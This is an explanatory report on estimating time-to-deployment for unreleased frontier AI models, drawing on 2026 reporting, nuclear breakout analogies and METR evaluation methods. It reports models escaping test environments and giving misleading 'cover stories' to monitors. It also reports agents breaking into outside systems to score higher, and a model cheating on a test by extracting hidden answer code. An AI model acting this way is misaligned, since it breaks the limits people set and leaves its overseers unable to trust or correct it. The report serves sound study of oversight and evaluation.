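# Estimating how soon an unreleased frontier AI model could be deployed

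## What time-to-deployment means and why people want to estimate it

Time-to-deployment is the time from a specified point in an AI model's development, such as the end of training, to a specified kind of release. The term matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a handful of companies build and use internally before customers can. An unreleased model is a trained model that people outside the developer cannot generally use, whether or not staff use it. To estimate how soon it could reach the public, a forecaster needs to know what it can do and how much work remains before release.

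Some delay between building a model and releasing it is normal. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), companies spend months testing and refining the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before releasing them to the public. By late 2026 the delay had become a political issue, because two leading developers held models that some of their employees did not want released at all.

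### The life of a model

A model's development starts with pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

During training, engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Staff can run and test a checkpoint like any other model while training continues. A checkpoint can already be highly capable. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview broke out of its closed test environment and emailed Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, after his colleagues asked it to try.

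Pretraining produces a system that continues text. Developers then train it to answer questions, use tools and carry out long tasks. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. At this stage, developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company that built a model uses it internally for real work and not only for testing. People disagree about where testing ends and deployment begins. For example, AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that Google's engineers had a coding assistant that was trained on the company's own data and unavailable to anyone outside.

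In a limited release, the developer gives selected outsiders access to a model. In April 2026 OpenAI was preparing a model for a small set of companies in its "Trusted Access for Cyber" programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), while Anthropic refused to release Mythos publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. A general release opens a model to ordinary customers, though many models never reach that stage. The two kinds of release can overlap. When OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model in September 2026, it initially kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

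At each of these stages, what a model appears able to do depends on how people use it. Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities with better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time per answer. A checkpoint that fails a programming task on a single attempt may solve it with the same weights once a tester lets it run its own code and try again fifty times.

### Latent capability, and three ways to count the time

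"Latent capability" has two meanings. It can refer to a finished model that the developer withholds, or to an ability that nobody has yet drawn out of a model, which may exist even in a model that millions of people already use. The first kind ends on a known date, when the model is released, but the second can last as long as users keep finding better ways to work with the model.

In August 2026 Anthropic described an internal system called "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Staff were already using it heavily for coding, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out on its own) and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident in its risk assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in capability, which meant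 it could not measure the model's full abilities well.

Three different quantities go by the name of "time to release", and forecasts go wrong when people swap one for another.

- **Observed lag** is the time that past models took between a starting point and release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, as TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* relates. Counted from the start of the hold, that is a lag of about four months.
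- **Expected time** is the forecast time to release under the developer's present plans and rules. In 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Anyone counting from that November had to add at least six weeks to the forecast. Anyone counting from the end of training had no reason to change it, which is why the starting point has to be explicit.
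- **Minimum time** is the shortest time in which a release could happen if the developer or a government made it the priority. Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of safety tests, one after another, and could finish them in three by hiring more testers and running them side by side. If nothing else holds up the release, the expected time is eight weeks and the minimum time is three.

Model 2 shows how much the last two can differ. Anthropic had no plan to release it, so there was no release date to forecast. But the model was already doing real work on Anthropic's computers, so its minimum time may have been short. It was probably not zero, because Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. A model built for trusted staff may also lack the protections needed for outside users.

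### Unreleased models in late 2026

The most discussed account of unreleased frontier models is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026. Mills wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers and that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said some of the most advanced models showed little of their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring that reasoning.

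Some of her sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. One version of this idea would let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics, without direct access to the full model.

Both companies replied on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that it has stronger models than the public can use.

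The story's claims about the size of the capability gap, the trouble with containment and the mood among staff rest on unnamed people. Two dozen sources are enough to show that there is a debate, but not how many of their colleagues hold a given view, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. There is firmer evidence that strong unreleased models exist. Mills pointed out that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

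In August, Anthropic described Model 2 more modestly. It reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but said the step was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6, an earlier model, to Mythos. This does not contradict the November report, since much can change in this industry in three months, but it is a reason not to treat "far more powerful" as a measurement.

Six days after Mills's report, Amodei published an essay on the measures his company was taking. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described one of them as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. TechTrenches, a commentator's blog hostile to the company, described a narrower hold on some newer models until misuse classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) improve, and noted that two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, had come out on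 9 November. The narrower description is more useful to a forecaster because, if the hold ends when the classifiers are good enough, the expected time to deployment depends on progress with classifiers and there is no fixed end date.

### Who needs the estimate

Developers need to estimate time-to-deployment so they can plan safeguards, the measures that limit misuse or misbehaviour once a model is in use. Often the safeguards also determine the release date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its preparedness framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September the company said that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and two days later it released the model, according to Axios' *AI models are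 becoming unknowable* (2026). Anyone forecasting the release in mid-August would have had to guess how long OpenAI would take to settle on restrictions it could accept, which turned out to be under three weeks.

Governments want to know how long they have to prepare. AI Frontiers called the period between when an ability first appears inside an AI company and when it is publicly released an "adaptation buffer". Cybersecurity firms with early access to the model could use that period to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers get a comparable tool.

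No single company controls how long the buffer lasts, however. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that this had done much good because others could so easily replicate the work, as quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Frontier models are much harder to copy now, but Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A government preparing for a particular ability should therefore estimate when any developer will first release it, even if another developer may have had it earlier.

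Outside evaluators need time to test a model seriously, and they can do little if they get access only a few days before launch. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, set out a plan in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to depend less on launch dates by assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. Even so, it helps an evaluator to know which models will be in use when an assessment is due.

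The last group wants to pace AI progress, that is, to keep capabilities from growing faster than safety work can match. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would require, so that the option exists if people need it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

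Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and argued that the slowing should begin, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment (making models behave as people intend).

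The Anthropic co-founder's plan for pacing AI development had three steps: give evaluators employee-like access inside each company, set common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not mean that training should halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier.

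### Why a limit on releases leaves a stock of models

Anyone who wants to slow AI has to choose a stage at which to do it, and release seems the natural one because it is public, so everyone can see whether a company has followed the rule. Limits on earlier stages are much harder to check. When Anthropic delayed pretraining, TechTrenches complained that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the actual one.

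A limit on releases does not stop training. Suppose a developer finishes a clearly better model every four months and a government forbids new releases for a year. The developer keeps working and has three new generations by the end of the year. It can then release the best of them as soon as the remaining tests and safeguards are done. The public would get a year's progress in one step, perhaps a few weeks after the ban ended. The same could happen sooner if the government lifted the ban in an emergency, or if a foreign rival released a comparable model and the ban lost support.

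During a ban on releases, staff could still use withheld models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. The ban might therefore not slow research, while the gap between private and public models would grow. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that companies already have a motive to keep their best research tools from competitors. If so, a release ban would hurt them less than its drafters might expect.

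Release limits are still useful because, while they hold, they keep dangerous abilities away from outside users and lengthen the adaptation buffer. But they only delay access, and the minimum time to deployment for the best withheld model is a measure of how quickly that delay could end. If the minimum is two weeks, the public could have access to that model within two weeks, whatever the official timetable.

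In November 2026, Amodei described Anthropic measures that affect its stock of unreleased models. Starting pretraining later slows the arrival of new models, and the hold on general release keeps some existing ones in the stock. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to TechTrenches. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on capability itself the same day, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

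### Danger before release

A long time-to-deployment can be falsely reassuring, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. METR argued this in January 2025 in a post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before release makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices, where the main danger is to the customer. METR thought powerful AI was more like dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, where society demands precautions long before their intended use.

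It described three dangers that a test just before launch would come too late to address: thieves could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse a model, and the model itself might pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Such behavior by the model could begin during training.

Events since then have borne out the third danger most clearly. According to Mills, the OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei involved unreleased models. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the cloud company Modal Labs to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) linked the company's pause in frontier training to an unreleased model's escape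 from its test environment.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also acknowledged three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The testers had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards, and an outside contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Those conditions are unusual, so the cases don't show that ordinary office use is equally risky. But this kind of testing is a normal part of preparing a model for release.

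There is less evidence of theft. AI Frontiers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, which is serious but much less so than stealing a model. METR based its reasoning about misuse by employees on motive and opportunity and gave no actual case.

METR considered testing before release probably necessary, but it also wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones before staff use it widely, because training is much harder to undo than the later steps. If a company withdraws a model from sale or tells its employees to stop using it, the risks from that use end. But someone can steal the weights once they exist, even if the company never trains or runs the model again. Model 2 therefore already carries this risk, even though it has no release date.

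## Choosing the model, the kind of release and the circumstances

To estimate when a company will release a new model, a forecaster has to specify which saved version of the model the estimate covers, which events start and end the period being estimated, how many people must have access by the end of it, and under what circumstances the developer is working. Otherwise, two well-informed people can give different answers and both be right, even if they count from the same day. One may count until thirty companies get access, and the other until anyone can open the model in an app.

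### Naming the model, the start and the end

A model can keep changing while it waits for release. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company has no customers demanding stable versions of a system it uses only internally. It can retrain the system, connect it to others and split it into variants at any time, without natural checkpoints. If a developer withholds a model in March and sells a product with a similar name in August, people may disagree about whether the March model was ever released.

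The question should therefore name one checkpoint and state which models derived from it count. A reasonable rule is to count a release that uses the same pretrained weights after further safety training, but not a smaller model trained to imitate the original (a distilled model). Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to disclose whether their internal models are fine-tuned or distilled relatives of public ones.

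The most definite start event is the end of pretraining, because the developer will have a record of the date, although outsiders rarely see it. First internal use is less definite, because some staff may use a model before others. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, so testers were working with the model before most of the staff. Anthropic also wrote that staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development. Internal use can therefore begin before training ends, and a forecaster who assumes that training ends first will get the lag wrong.

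The measured period could also start when the model first passes the developer's release tests. This starting point excludes any weeks the model spent failing those tests, so it would appeal to a developer that wants to look quick.

The release, which is the end event, is often easier to observe than the start event. Developers usually give selected partners access first. A paid interface lets customers' own software send requests to the model, and a mass consumer product offers it to anyone through an app or website. In each case the developer runs the model and can still restrict or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot take them back.

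### One model, twelve answers

Suppose a developer builds a model called Heron. Pretraining ends on 1 March. Engineers begin using Heron for real work on 20 March, while further training continues. On 1 May the checkpoint intended for release passes its last required test. Thirty partner companies get access on 4 May, paying customers on 22 May and users of the consumer app on 1 July. The developer publishes the weights on 1 September.

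| Clock starts at | Selected partners | Paid interface | Consumer app | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining (1 March) | 64 days | 82 days | 122 days | 184 days |
| First internal use (20 March) | 45 days | 63 days | 103 days | 165 days |
| Last required test passed (1 May) | 3 days | 21 days | 61 days | 123 days |

The answers range from three days to six months, and all are correct. A journalist could write that Heron reached customers three days after approval, and a regulator could write that the public waited four months for it.

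Even the consumer release may not have a single date. Suppose only 2% of the app's users get Heron on 1 July and the rest get it on 12 August. The consumer release then came either 122 or 164 days after the end of pretraining. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by specifying a scale, such as "at least ten million people can use it" or "at least half of paying customers can use it".

The estimate depends just as much on the circumstances. Heron's dates are based on the developer following its usual rules at its usual pace, but a rival's launch might have made the developer hurry. Anyone asking about Heron should therefore specify whether they want the expected time or the minimum time, and state any ban, emergency or chip shortage that the forecaster should assume.

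### Two meanings of internal deployment

People who choose first internal use as the start event still have to agree on what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. On this definition, internal deployment ends when outsiders get access, so its length conveniently equals the lag between first internal use and release. But the definition excludes a public model that the developer's staff also use to write training code, even if their use is riskier than anything customers do with it.

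Charnock and colleagues reject the definition for that reason. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", which materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. Examples include machine-learning engineering, generating training data and evaluating other models. They argue that for most concerns, such as how much autonomy a model has inside the company, it does not matter whether the public can also use it.

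They use the term "unreleased models" only for models available to the developer and almost no one else. They think these models carry some risks of their own. For example, outsiders may find it especially hard to judge what the most advanced ones can do, and therefore how much damage someone could do with a stolen copy.

The privileged-task definition also has gaps. A company might use a withheld model to moderate posts or analyse its users' private behaviour. Kwon and Casper list both among the high-stakes internal uses of AI, but they aren't obviously privileged tasks. Neither definition covers a finished checkpoint that nobody is using, even though it could be weeks from release.

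| Model | Internally deployed, if that means exclusive availability | Internally deployed, if that means privileged tasks | Unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model that also writes the developer's training code | No | Yes | No |
| Withheld model that writes training code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withheld model that only moderates users' posts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finished checkpoint that nobody uses | No | No | Yes |

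The last column is the most useful for forecasting releases because it includes every model that could still come out. A forecaster can avoid the dispute by recording separately whether outsiders can use a model and whether staff use it for real work.

Lawmakers cannot easily avoid defining deployment, because legal duties may depend on when a model counts as deployed. Kwon and Casper found that a federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be enforceable only once a developer released a system externally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do address internal use, but they don't define "extensively", the word that determines when their provisions on it apply. The European Union's AI Act appears to apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems built and used solely for scientific research.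 Lawyers applying different statutes could therefore give the same model deployment dates that are months apart.

### Nuclear latency and breakout time

Nuclear analysts have a similar problem with nuclear latency, the capacity to build nuclear weapons, whether or not a country has any. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan asked how quickly governments with different levels of expertise and technology could develop a weapon if they chose to. Many never choose to, and in *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compiled data for 1939 to 2012 and found that latency was far more common than proliferation.

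The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) defines breakout time, a narrower measure, as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, for one bomb. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

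The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* calculates the breakout time for centrifuges with a combined capacity of 6,000 separative work units a year. These units measure enrichment effort. If each kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes 17.70 units, the centrifuges can produce about 338 kilograms a year, which contain about 305 kilograms of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If the centrifuges run perfectly, they could produce about twelve significant quantities a year, or one a month, so the breakout time is one month.

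Different assumptions give very different results. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut to about an eighth, which would shorten the month to about four days. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* assumed that Iran would want five warheads instead of one bomb, and concluded that it could not dash to an arsenal within a practical length of time. Choosing the number of warheads is a choice about scale, like choosing between a release to thirty partner companies and one to ten million app users.

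### How the Iran estimates changed

A country's breakout time can depend as much on the uranium it already has as on its centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association, enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran had almost enough 20%-enriched uranium to make one bomb if enriched further, and analysts put its breakout time at two to three months. The 2015 nuclear deal capped its stockpile at a much lower enrichment level and limited the number of working centrifuges, which raised the estimate to about twelve months.

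The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* put the breakout time in February 2020 at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. By March 2022 an American official was estimating it at as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

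The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* gave a shorter estimate than the official's "one week". By then Iran had 43.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 26 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. The two estimates differ largely because they measure the time to different events. The official estimated the time to weapons-grade uranium, while the institute estimated the time to a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium in any form.

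None of these figures measures the time to a usable weapon, because Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal, shape it into a core, build the rest of the device and fit it to a missile. When negotiators concluded the 2015 deal, American intelligence agencies thought that Iran would need a year to build a device, not counting the production of fissile material. They also thought that Iran could produce the material while it built the device, so the total was about one year, not two.

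In April 2022 an official told the Congressional Research Service that the weapon work would still take about a year. The breakout estimate had fallen roughly fiftyfold since the deal, but the time to a weapon had barely changed because enrichment was no longer the slowest step. Likewise, a developer that halves the time it spends on safety tests may deploy no sooner if it is also waiting for chips.

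Estimates of how long the weapon work would take also vary. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but he did not explain his assumptions. According to the Arms Control Association, leaked reports of a 2020 Israeli assessment gave six months for the material and about two years for a bomb.

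The IAEA is more explicit about what its time estimates cover, so someone who disagrees with them can see which assumption to challenge. Its safeguards glossary gives seven to ten days to make finished bomb components from highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure uranium compounds such as oxide, and three to twelve months from uranium enriched to less than 20%. These times assume that the factories exist, their operators have tested the processes and the non-nuclear parts are ready. They exclude transport to the factory and final assembly.

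The estimates changed again after the June 2025 attacks on Iran. Bulin, in *Iranʼs ability to create nuclear weapons has not diminished, even despite war*, relayed a report that American agencies had put the time to a weapon at three to six months before the attacks and at about nine months to a year afterwards. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported that the estimate had not changed two months into another war that year. Iran probably still had its enriched uranium, and further bombing did little to lengthen the time without removing or destroying it.

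The Arms Control Association stresses that breakout time measures capacity, not intent, so a short one does not mean that a country is about to build a bomb. Iran's breakout time shrank during 2019 and 2020, yet the US State Department judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. In the terms used for AI releases, breakout time is a minimum, not a forecast of what a government or company will do.

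### Breakout and latency in AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines *breakout time* as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, probably in violation of an agreement. This period can start before the dangerous model exists, whereas time-to-deployment concerns a model that a developer has already built or is building.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why such an estimate needs a date. In Gan's model, two rival powers agree to pause frontier AI while one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need twelve months to catch up. Catching up would take longer than six months because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that flow shrinks as the gap closes.

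Gan's calculation assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause. By the 24th month, catching up would take only 5.74 months, although the capability gap is unchanged. His inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so the numbers are not predictions, but the same mechanism could plausibly apply to releases. If a developer keeps adding chips while it withholds a model, a minimum time estimated in January may be too long by July.

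In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Lawfare, 2026), Ward-Jackson and McBride argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier and should instead aim for "AI latency", the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to the best foreign ones. Their nuclear example is Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium.

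Under the proposal, a coalition of willing countries would run a programme to adapt and distil open-weight models (those with published weights) and invest in shared computing and datasets. They would also develop local talent, prepare their public services to switch suppliers, and agree on which events, such as sudden export restrictions, would trigger a rapid build-up. Ward-Jackson and McBride consider the agreement on triggers critical and want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the alliance's mutual-defence clause, because governments that cannot agree on what counts as a crisis may do nothing when one comes.

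A trigger would give the plan a clear start event. The end event is less clear, because "good enough" is a matter of opinion and the proposal sets no time limit. Governments could set a testable requirement, for example that a replacement model be running a named public service within 60 days of an export ban.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Model weights are easy to copy, so a developer with a model ready for one customer needs more chips to serve a million customers but does not need to train the model again. Nuclear weapons are different because every bomb needs its own fissile material, and ten bombs take about ten times as much as one. Inspectors account for uranium by checking whether any is missing from the stockpile. A similar check would not reveal the theft of a model, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place.

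Capability has no agreed threshold either. Analysts dispute the 25-kilogram figure, but they can all calculate with it and see how much the answer changes. AI has no test score that analysts can all use in this way. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report results on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering, but acknowledge that the strongest models may score near the top on both. The question of when a stated number of people will be able to use a model is therefore less ambitious, but much easier to settle, than the question of when it will become "dangerous enough".

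The most serious difference is the lack of routine inspections. Kwon and Casper write that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do. California and New York require risk summaries but not the underlying test data. Charnock and colleagues note that METR gained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report in early 2026, but this was the first such assessment across companies and not a regular inspection program.

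Iran's case shows how estimates become less certain without inspections. Stephen N R reported in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, in November 2026, that the IAEA had been unable to verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60% uranium since the attacks of June 2025. The Congressional Research Service says the current timeline for building a weapon is unclear. Even the old one-year breakout estimate covered only the facilities Iran had declared, although American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

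Unlike analysts of Iran, outsiders who study AI companies usually have no last verified count to work from, and they may not know that a model exists until someone leaks it or the developer announces it.

### A question that two people can settle

Because outsiders see so little, the question should also name a cut-off date and the public evidence that will settle it. Without a cut-off date, the question will stay open forever if the model never comes out, as may happen with Anthropic's Model 2.

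For Heron, a forecaster might ask on 2 March: "How many days after pretraining ended on 1 March will at least ten million people be able to use Heron, or a model with the same pretrained weights, in the developer's consumer app? Give the expected time, assuming the developer keeps its current safety rules and no government forbids the release. Use the developer's published user figures, and answer 'not released' if the ten million threshold has not been reached by 31 December."

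The general form is:

> As of [date], how many days after [start event] will [developer] make [named checkpoint, or a descendant that meets a stated rule] available through [end event] to at least [number and kind of users]? The forecast assumes [rules, resources and outside events] and gives the [expected or minimum] time. The answer will be settled by [public evidence], and it will be "not released" if the model has not been made available in this way by [cut-off date].

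## Testing what an unreleased model can do

Once a forecaster has named a checkpoint, an evaluator has to test what it can do. The evaluator gives the model tasks under known conditions, scores its work and checks whether better tools or more computing time would raise the score. A strong result can bring the release forward by giving the developer more reason to sell the model, but it can also delay the release because the developer may have to build better safeguards first.

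Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer cooperates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models that METR has published since March 2023. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Running the test

The evaluator first chooses a checkpoint, ideally the version the developer intends to release or one very like it, because further training can change what a model can do. A model fresh from pretraining, for example, may fail a test only because it has not yet learned to follow instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that some developers have explored a shortcut. They test a nearby checkpoint thoroughly, then use automated measurements to check that later versions do not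 differ much from it. The Forum did not yet consider this reliable.

If the test concerns dangerous abilities, the evaluator also has to deal with refusals, because a model can score zero on a hacking test by declining to hack. Attackers can often get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts or a little fine-tuning, so a test that counts refusals as failures would understate what attackers could do with the model. Developers therefore keep low-refusal versions for testing, which have weaker safety training and sometimes extra training in the ability under test. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not yet public, OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. In a test of ordinary office work, the evaluator can leave the refusals in place, because customers will run into them too.

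The model also needs a scaffold, the program that lets it use tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix any failures unrelated to the model's ability, before moving to a larger set of test tasks. Tuning the scaffold on the test tasks would inflate the score.

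METR then runs each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks and some tasks turn out to be faulty. Staff also have to check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to raise the elicitation effort until the gains level off. Here is how that might look for Heron, the invented model from the previous section, on a set of programming tasks:

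| Effort | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Basic scaffold, 1 million tokens per task | 41% |
| Basic scaffold, 4 million tokens | 52% |
| Improved scaffold after a week of engineering, 4 million tokens | 60% |
| Improved scaffold, 16 million tokens | 61% |
| Two more weeks of engineering, 16 million tokens | 62% |

The first week of work and the first increase in tokens added 19 percentage points, and everything after that added two. The evaluator can reasonably stop and report 62%, along with the 16 million tokens and three weeks of engineering it took. The score is hard to use without those details, because another team might correctly report 52% for the same model. Heron's score has levelled off, but a method that nobody tried, such as fine-tuning on similar tasks, might raise it again.

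### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model should complete half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When a model completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

To get the human times, METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks. It then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is:

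> p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its results varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

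To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. METR's January 2026 update enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest. On the larger test, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. METR acknowledged that even the larger test had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

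When a model solves nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and a handful of results can move that point by many hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects shorter estimates. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes with the January update.

Cheating can distort the number even more. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

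| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The range is so wide partly because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

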